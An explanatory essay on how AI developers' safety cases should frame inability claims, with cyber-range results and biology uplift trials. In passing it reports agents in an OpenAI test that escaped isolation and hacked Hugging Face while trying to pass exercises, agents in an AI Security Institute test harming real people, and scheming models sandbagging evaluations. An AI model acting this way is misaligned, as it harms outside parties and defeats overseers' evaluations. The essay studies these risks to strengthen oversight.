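# Whether AI Inability Claims Should Cover the Model Alone or Human-AI Teams

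## What an inability claim says and which users it covers

Developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test new models before release for abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as running a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. If the tests find no such ability, the developer can cite that result as a reason to release the model. The developer is then making an inability claim, which is a claim that the model could not cause a given harm even with its safeguards removed. Although the claim describes only the model, most of these harms require a person who intends them, and a model that fails at a task on its own may still help a person succeed. Whether it helps enough may depend on who is using it, so an inability claim is incomplete until the developer specifies the user.

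Such claims belong in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which people began to doubt that fixed design rules made developers examine their own systems' safety thoroughly. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. Critics object that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a weak one gives false assurance. The approach has still spread to the safety policies of leading AI developers and to international research agendas, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026).

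Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They sketch an example for an imaginary model. Its scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and it allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds (the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it act over many steps). The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and consultations with experts.

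### The steps of an inability argument

Inability is one of four grounds on which a developer could rest a safety case, according to Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They explain the four by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), or in jail (control, where restrictions hold the model back), or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond (deference, where a credible AI adviser gives the assurance). An infant is harmless with or without a jail. An inability argument accordingly has to hold in any realistic setting, including one in which the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it. Its standard form has six premises:

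1. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of attackers, has identified strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe and testable, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training on examples of how to do them.
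4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at these tasks.
5. The model will go on failing them throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding harmful strategies.

The sixth premise depends most on who the user is. To support it, a developer would have to identify the people who might misuse the model, estimate their resources and motivation, and show that its own testers can match them. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers will miss some strategies and will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. They propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model also fails easier versions of the task, so that it would still fail the real one if an attacker improved its performance moderately. *Safety case template for ‘inability’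 arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

The third and fourth premises are about the model's failure and don't involve a user. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the feared strategy is that terrorists ask a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly. The strategy requires a human-AI team (one or more people working towards a goal with a model), but the test measures the model alone. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that failure on the test rules out success with the strategy. Whether that is true depends on what the person contributes.

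### From a safety objective to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. The template's top-level objective is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level separates conventional attacks, which experts understand well enough to list, from novel ones, which a developer can only watch for after release and respond to with an emergency plan. Conventional attacks are then divided into threat models (called "risk models" in the paper), each made up of an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The developer examines at least the easiest of these.

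In their worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to discover and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst or an engineer, with little or no knowledge of security, and the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Each has up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation, so they differ only in skill.

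Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks. The template has two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must find a string hidden in a target system. One suite tests discovering vulnerabilities and the other tests exploiting them. To set a pass mark for each suite, evaluators should know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search to help them. The statement at the bottom of the structure is one that evaluators can settle with a test, such as that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite.

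Each step down this ladder depends on a side claim that the step is sound. For example, the chosen tasks must resemble the real work, and the evaluators must have put enough effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to many of these side claims. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. One defeater is that commercial pressure gives a developer an incentive to choose tasks that its model does badly.

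The template does not specify who takes the test. In a fully automated evaluation, or autonomous run, the model works through the tasks inside a scaffold and software marks the result. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person may add prompts, adjust the scaffold or give other guidance, and evaluators can vary this help to find the least the model needs. The third option is a human trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results.

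Which of these a developer needs depends on the threat model, and some threat models may require several. A human trial shows most directly whether a model lowers the skill needed for an attack. But it can miss cases where someone with technical skill builds an agent around the model that does better than the same person would by chatting with it. An automated test is better at detecting those cases. How much effort evaluators must put into eliciting the model's capabilities also depends on the threat model. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, but a sophisticated attacker requires a thorough search for the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning.

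Goemans and colleagues develop in detail only the set-up with human oversight, and their example of a bottom-level statement compares a model's score with a human baseline. That comparison does not fully support the claim above it. A model could score below an apprentice on its own and still help a non-expert outscore the apprentice, if the non-expert supplies what the model lacks. It could also outscore the apprentice on its own but be of little use to someone who cannot act on its output.

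### The claim in general form

With the cyber content removed, the claim that such a safety case has to support is this:

> No user of type A, with resources R and time T, can use model M to reach outcome O with probability above p.

In the worked example, A is the technical non-expert, R is $1,000 and commercially available tools, T is several weeks, and O is a successful attack on infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues give p no number because they think nobody can yet reliably link test results to a numerical risk. A simple calculation supports their view. If 100 people a year tried to cause the event in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below one in a billion to keep the yearly chance below one in ten million. A trial in which all 1,000 participants failed would show, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt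 is below about 0.3 percent.

T also matters because people can try again. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. "No user" is a demanding phrase because it covers even the most able and persistent user of the type, while a trial's result is usually an average.

Suppose first that A is nobody, so the model has a goal and tools but no substantive human help. R then consists of things like computing power and access to accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a survey by an association of AI developers, lists a threshold of this form from Meta, the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme (roughly, to pursue misaligned goals covertly) also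 involves no human attacker. Outside reviewers examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). An inability claim that assumes no human help leaves a good deal uncovered. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model incapable of planning to slip vulnerabilities into critical software might still do so after a malicious person had fine-tuned it for the purpose.

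If A is a novice, meaning someone with at most a basic technical background and no specialist training in the harmful task, the model has to supply nearly all the expertise. The person supplies the intention and decides which advice to follow. Even "novice" needs a careful definition. For a trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science for the biological part and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. They set no minimum for the nuclear part.

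A skilled group, meaning a non-state team with relevant experts, money and time, can notice the model's errors and do the steps at which the model fails. An inability claim that covers such a group therefore requires that the group fall short even when the model has to fill only a few gaps. The group's budget can also be much larger than an individual's. In the tiers of Goemans and colleagues, a practitioner with three to ten years' experience still has only $1,000, but companies that sell intrusion services share a tier with moderately resourced states, at $1 million to $10 million and several months per operation.

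A state program has its own experts, facilities and secret data. Goemans and colleagues assume the best-resourced states can spend up to $1 billion and years on an operation, and warn that such states may fine-tune a model on data that evaluators never see. Developers' published thresholds barely cover attackers like these. For cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum found agreement on two dangers: significant help to people with limited expertise, and fully autonomous attacks. It generally found no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced actors, though they may be able to do the most harm. Some state programs could reach O without a model, in which case the claim in the form above is false whatever M can do.

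### Absolute success and uplift

The general form is an absolute claim, which sets an upper limit on P₁, the probability that a user reaches O with the model. An uplift claim sets an upper limit on the gain over P₀, the probability that the same user reaches O without the model. This gain is either the difference P₁ − P₀ or the ratio P₁/P₀, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses to measure attack efficacy.

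Suppose a developer makes an absolute claim that no user will succeed more than 5 percent of the time with the model, and an uplift claim that the model will not double any user's chance of success. If the model raises a novice's chance from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the absolute claim holds for that user, but the uplift claim fails because the chance has risen tenfold. If the model raises a skilled group's chance from 20 percent to 22 percent, the uplift claim holds, but the absolute claim fails because the group was already above 5 percent without the model.

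It also matters whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. The novice's chance of success rises tenfold, which is 0.9 percentage points, while the group's rises by 2 points, a much smaller relative increase. But if a thousand such novices and ten such groups made the attempt, the model would add about nine successes among the novices and 0.2 among the groups. When A is nobody, absolute success and uplift are largely the same, because P₀, the chance of success without the model, is zero unless the comparison is with another model.

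The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all the biosafety thresholds then in use concerned uplift, meaning help to human actors beyond some baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. According to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), in June 2025 Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Meta asked whether a model made anything possible that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a novice starts with a 1 percent chance of success and each of four successive releases multiplies that chance by 1.5, the chance ends just above 5 percent, even though every developer has kept the promise not to double it.

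Definitions of uplift also differ. Goemans and colleagues count only a rise to the level of a higher tier of attacker, so a non-expert who gets most of the way to apprentice level shows no uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organization RAND, the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenAI use the term in conflicting ways. It adds that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline already includes AI help. Romero-Severson and colleagues, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), argue that the definition should follow from an explicit threat model and could be as simple as success or failure after a given time.

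Absolute and relative criteria gave different results in a trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon. The 527 non-expert participants wrote attack plans, some with only public tools, some with a pre-release model, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had model help. The relative criterion, material uplift, required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The team confirmed it only for radiological weapons. An absolute criterion applied to model-assisted work alone. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the type of weapon, which exceeded the 10 percent limit for all four types. The chemical plans also exceeded a limit on the estimated likelihood of mass casualties,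 a limit the team had derived from past real-world attempts, although the model had given no material uplift for chemical weapons.

The participants only made plans, and with 35 to 49 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest gain. On these results, a developer could report no confirmed material uplift for three of the four types of weapon, but it could not claim for any of the four that the model falls short of expert-level instruction. Amazon responded with adversarial training and updated content moderation, after which the model no longer exceeded the limits. But those measures are safeguards, and an inability claim has to hold without them.

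## The view that the model should be tested alone

The simplest view is that only the model's own failure should count. The developer claims inability if the model clearly fails in autonomous runs, without substantive human help. Someone can hold this view and still accept that most harms involve a human attacker, as long as they think that a test without one gives firmer evidence and that the developer can address the human contribution in a separate argument.

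### Reasons to leave people out of the test

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat. Amazon's trial on weapons planning needed hundreds of participants, while an autonomous run needs little more than computing power. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an article on a news site, estimates that an OpenAI model's quickest break-in to a simulated company network cost $50. A failed run usually costs more than a quick success, because the model uses up its whole budget. But even at $500 each, 300 runs would cost $150,000. If the model failed every time, evaluators could say with 95 percent confidence that its chance of success in that set-up is below about 1 percent. More runs on the same network would not show that this limit holds for a different one.

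Autonomous runs also keep the operator's skill out of the score. Two people using the same model may get very different results, so a human-AI team's score mixes the model's ability with the operator's. In an autonomous run, evaluators fix the instructions, scaffold and budget beforehand, so another laboratory can repeat the test on next year's model and attribute the change in score to the model. Evaluators can also publish the pass mark before they know the result, which makes a bad result harder for a developer to explain away. The skill of whoever builds the scaffold still affects the outcome, but it affects every model's outcome in the same way, and outsiders can inspect the scaffold.

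For an inability claim, the most important argument is that a user can delegate the whole task to the model. Whatever the model achieves alone, a user with the same access, scaffold and money can achieve by typing in the goal and waiting. One autonomous success at the harmful task therefore refutes the inability claim for every such user, from a novice to a state program. An autonomous failure proves much less, since a user might have stepped in where the model went wrong. The argument also works better for hacking than for biology, because a model can carry out an entire cyberattack on computers, while a biological weapon requires laboratory work that a novice can't delegate to a chatbot.

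### Harm with no attacker

Some threat models have no human operator to include in the test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* treats the risk from scheming as the product of three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. A developer can make an inability argument about the first factor (the model can't scheme) or the last (its scheming could do no serious harm, even if nobody tried to stop it). Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can scheme and a 10% chance that it would if it could. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the developer has to show that scheming would lead to an unacceptable outcome less than 2% of the time. A trial with novices would provide almost no evidence about any of these probabilities.

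The same threat model gives a serious reason to doubt inability claims, because a scheming model might underperform on purpose so that evaluators rate it as only moderately risky when it is very dangerous. An autonomous run is vulnerable to this because its score depends entirely on the model's own effort. This is one reason inability arguments include fine-tuning on the test tasks.

AI models have already caused harm without a human attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing several models on hacking exercises with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI had meant the models to work in isolation, but they gained access to the internet, exchanged messages, and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models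 and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. Its agents (copies of the model, each working on its own exercise) had become stuck and went looking for answers elsewhere. Of the exercises they discussed with one another, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI took the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

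Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, although people had set the models to work on hacking, supplied a great deal of computing power and reduced the safeguards. OpenAI's account describes mostly cheating to pass a test, rather than the long-term covert plans that people usually mean by scheming. But a safety case limited to malicious users would not have covered this event, whatever type of user it specified.

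In this incident, the agents shared discoveries and continued one another's work, and so achieved much more than OpenAI thinks any one of them might have alone. Testing one isolated copy could therefore understate what the model can do without human help. For this threat model, the developer needs to show that many copies fail when they can cooperate.

Autonomous tests also cost more than the price of computing suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident in which agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Afterwards it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. The need for realistic tools will often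 conflict with the need for safe containment, and both needs grow with the model's ability.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Much of the best evidence on what models can do without help comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the AI Security Institute, used two ranges, a company network that takes 32 steps to capture and an industrial control system that takes 7. In these ranges a model has to combine several skills over a long sequence of actions, whereas a capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill. The institute ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, and varied how many tokens each could use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so their number roughly measures how much computing the model does.

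With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the institute saw no sign of the gains leveling off. This supports the argument about delegation, because using the extra tokens required no particular technical skill from the operator, and a person with money but no knowledge of hacking could buy the same improvement.

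The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the institute estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

Based on those results, a developer could have argued that no available model was able to finish either attack alone, but that argument would soon have been out of date. The table below draws on three later reports from the AI Security Institute, all published in 2026: *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April), *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May), and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December). The institute calls the 32-step range "The Last Ones" and the 7-step range "Cooling Tower". Zero Energy is a newer and harder company network.

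| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
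| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two original ranges were easy targets in some respects. The attacker started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and the models had to find their own route through it because the institute did not plant one. But it had no security team either, and Thesis9 reports that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Testing without safeguards is right for an inability claim, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released product.

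These results don't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company, but a developer making an inability claim has to show that it couldn't. If the model passes every run on the hardest available range, the developer has no failed test to cite. The developer would then need to use a harder range with active defenders, or drop the inability claim for cyberattacks and rely on safeguards.

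### What the safety case would have to show

A developer who chooses autonomous runs has to give the model a scaffold and a budget at least as good as users will have. The AI Security Institute's later *More compute, more capability* suggests that low budgets have hidden much of what models can do. It reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure even for a model capable of the whole attack. The institute also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert if the model is to succeed at it 80 percent of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

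This requirement conflicts with one of the main attractions of autonomous runs, which is that a fixed set-up makes it easier to measure a trend. To compare models over time, the institute keeps to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold in its time-horizon tests, and it acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. A safety case needs the best set-up anyone could reasonably build, which changes from month to month and depends on the evaluators' skill. One practical check is to give a second team several weeks to raise the score, and if it succeeds easily, the first team had not tried hard enough.

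If performance stops improving beyond some number of tokens, evaluators need only test up to that point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports such a plateau for models from every release period it covers, but also reports that the largest useful token budget grows over time. The institute found no plateau on its company range. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. In the institute's wider tests, extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program, and on a set of health questions every model leveled off within its usual budget. Hacking gives a model constant feedback, so a developer should expect to need large budgets for hacking tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with the AI security company Irregular, reaches the same conclusion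 about recent models.

When performance shows no sign of levelling off, the developer could instead estimate how many tokens the model would need to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company range with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If it kept gaining about six steps per tenfold increase, it would need tens of billions of tokens to finish all 32, and the developer could compare that number with the resources R in the claim. This estimate is rough at best, because the steps differ in difficulty and a model that gets past the step where it was stuck may quickly complete the next ten.

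The developer also has to allow for repeated attempts. At Claude Mythos Preview's initial rate of finishing The Last Ones, a user who made five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of finishing it at least once.

The developer then has to leave a margin for later improvement. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same name as the one the AI Security Institute tested in April, finished The Last Ones twice as often and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. A safety case written for the earlier version would have been out of date within weeks. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. The next models beat that trend. A developer allowing for a year of progress at the estimated rate would have to show that the model fails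 even at tasks about one-sixth as long as the dangerous one. This is probably too strict for a model whose weights never change, since the trend comes mostly from new models, and better prompts and scaffolds alone would add less. It is more reasonable for a product that the developer keeps updating. Evaluators have little basis for choosing a smaller margin with confidence. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard.

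It is hardest to show that human help would not close the gap, and the score from an autonomous run can't establish this. For example, suppose two models, X and Y, attempt an attack with 32 steps. X has a 79 percent chance of success at every step, while Y has a 95 percent chance at 30 of the steps but only a 5 percent chance at the other two. Working alone, each completes the attack about once in 1,900 attempts, so the test can't distinguish them. If a human partner does the two hardest steps for each model, X still succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, but Y succeeds 21 percent of the time.

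So the developer has to look at where the runs fail as well as how often. If the failures are scattered over many steps, the partner would have to do much of the attack, and someone who could do that may not need the model. If they cluster at one or two steps, evaluators should complete those steps themselves and let the model continue. In the AI Security Institute's first test of Claude Mythos Preview on the Cooling Tower range, for example, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment that the range was built to test. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A partner who knew how to get through the network might have found out what the model could do against the equipment.

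### The charge of "autonomy-first bias"

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses this point to object to the whole approach. Early evaluations of cyber risk mainly tested whether a model could carry out a complete intrusion without human involvement. Irregular argues that such tests have an "autonomy-first bias". They emphasize success at the full task and obscure progress on the steps where attackers tend to get stuck, such as finding a vulnerability or turning it into a working attack. Those steps have traditionally required rare expertise. If a model can do them reliably, a person can direct the rest of the operation, and the model's inability to do everything by itself matters much less.

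Irregular is also concerned with the number of attacks. In its view, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion today because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. If a model halves the expert time each attack takes, the same experts can attack twice as many companies, even if their chance of success against each stays the same. An inability claim that limits the probability of success per attempt would not reflect this change. This part of the objection applies to inability claims in general, whether the model is tested alone or with people.

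A version of this criticism is several years older. In 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, reported that its language-model agents had completed only the easier tasks in a set related to surviving and spreading without human help. An early critic replied that the group had tested whether its own agent could do the tasks, when the important question was whether any agent ever could, given a reasonable number of tries and some assistance. The critic gave one of the failed tasks, counting the dogs in an image, to ChatGPT with no scaffold, passed back only the error messages, and got a reasonable answer. The critic also thought that a moderately technical person could piece together solutions to nearly all of the tasks using public models, and recommended looking at what people and models could do together.

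One person's attempt at a task or two is weak evidence, and the critic wondered whether ChatGPT had improved since the original test. The reply also combines two complaints that have different remedies. If the agent failed because its scaffold was poor or it had too few tries, evaluators can fix that without adding people to the test. If it failed because it needed a person's judgment, a bigger budget may not help.

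Defenders of autonomous runs can similarly answer Irregular that evaluators can also test the difficult steps automatically, as Irregular itself does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one set of tests that requires a full attack from start to finish, on which the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of 22 short challenges, each confined to a well-defined task, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. The AI Security Institute has also long used both kinds of test. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and finished the 32-step attack in 30 percent of its runs. A developer who cited only the second figure would have hidden much of the model's value to an attacker, but the test that showed this value involved no human partner.

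This is a good answer to the objection that autonomous runs must overlook progress on single steps. It requires the developer to report both kinds of result, and to treat a high score on the difficult steps as a reason to doubt the inability claim even when the model can't complete the attack. If the model fails the whole attack and also fails each of the steps where attackers usually get stuck, the claim that it would still fail with human help becomes much more plausible.

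The answer is incomplete, however. Evaluators have to decide in advance which steps limit attackers, and a skilled attacker might divide the work differently. A short challenge also gives the model a clearly stated problem, whereas in a real operation someone has to notice which problem to give the model and recognize whether its answer is any good. A novice may be unable to do either, so the score on single steps may overstate the danger. An expert may get more from the model than its score suggests, because a failed attempt can still contain the one idea the expert was missing, and a test that checks only whether the model found the flag doesn't count that.

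## The view that the claim should cover novices using the model

A developer worried about novices has to test them with the model, because an autonomous run can't show what an untrained person would do with its output. On this view, the developer may claim inability if novices with the model still fail at the harmful task, or do hardly better than novices without it. The worked example from Goemans and colleagues takes this approach, since its user is a technical non-expert.

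### Why novices might matter most

One argument for this view is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would use a biological weapon to kill on a large scale if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 potential attackers. If 200,000 residents have a doctorate in biology, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.2. Suppose also that an attacker with a doctorate has a 10 percent chance of success and anyone else has a 0.01 percent chance. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.02 from the experts and 0.03 from everyone else. A model that doubles the experts' chance adds 0.02 expected successful attacks, while one that raises everyone else's chance to 1 percent, still far below the experts', adds almost 3.

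These figures are invented. The conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values, but it assumes that lack of skill is what stops novices now. Someone who also lacks money, materials or the patience for months of laboratory work may remain harmless however good the model's advice is.

Skill may be the main obstacle in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that governments can restrict access to the material for a nuclear bomb, whereas people with modest resources can buy the equipment and reagents for biological work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think even the skill obstacle is lower than many people assume. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and can learn to carry out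 a whole protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. They base their estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial.

### The rule about the easiest scenarios

No developer can run a trial for every kind of attacker. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose that developers test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't enable even these, they consider a harder scenario unlikely to be of high concern. If that is right, a trial in which novices fail is also considerable evidence about skilled groups.

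The rule works when the harder scenario requires everything from the model that the easier one does, and more. A model that can't explain a standard attack is unlikely to invent a new one. But a more skilled user needs less from the model. Suppose an attack depends on 20 technical decisions, and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. A novice who relies on it for all 20 has about a 1 percent chance of getting everything right. An expert who knows 18 of the answers and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the other two also has a 1 percent chance without the model, but a 64 percent chance with it. A trial with novices would correctly find that the model is nearly useless to them, but a developer who applied the rule would wrongly conclude that it is nearly useless to experts too.

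Current models seem to make the kind of mistake that an expert can correct. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan molecular cloning, in which a biologist assembles pieces of DNA and copies them inside cells. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27 percent of the tasks that involved developing a protocol, and it left 14 of 50 unsolved even with ten attempts at each. The errors that ruined a protocol were mostly ones that an experienced molecular biologist routinely checks for, and they rarely came from missing basic knowledge. No biologist worked with the models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much an expert would gain, but it suggests that some protocols that would fail for a novice would work after an expert made a few corrections.

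*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, similarly suggests that even users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic has also found that users with more expertise got more from its model.

The rule can be fixed if "easiest" refers to how much the model has to contribute rather than how skilled the attacker is. Goemans and colleagues' wording allows this reading, although their example uses a non-expert. The easiest scenario for the model may then be helping an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge. A novice trial doesn't test that scenario, so a developer who tests only novices should limit the claim to novices.

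### Trials in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest physical test of novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They knew the goal of each task but had no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

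The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing the virus. Four people with a model did so (5.2 percent), as did five with the internet alone (6.6 percent). This is no sign of a benefit, but with only nine successes it is weak evidence against one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 percent with a model and 19 percent without. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

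The intermediate results look better for the models. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group that had only the internet, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for all but one, more of the model group reached the step. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this pooled analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

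*Measuring skill-based uplift* describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, making bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about a quarter of the time. On the second attempt, one more person in each group finished. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the study did not really test novices working alone.

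The Los Alamos team concluded that studies of this kind should describe in detail where people succeed and fail, and should not aim for statistical significance. This is sensible advice for studying how a model helps, but it is less useful for an inability claim, which needs an upper limit on how often novices succeed. Five participants are too few to establish that limit.

### Why novices do better on paper

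The benefit to novices is much clearer in written work. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible protocol was one that scored at least 5 out of 10, and a lower score meant that something essential was missing. The institute tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also made novices far more accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

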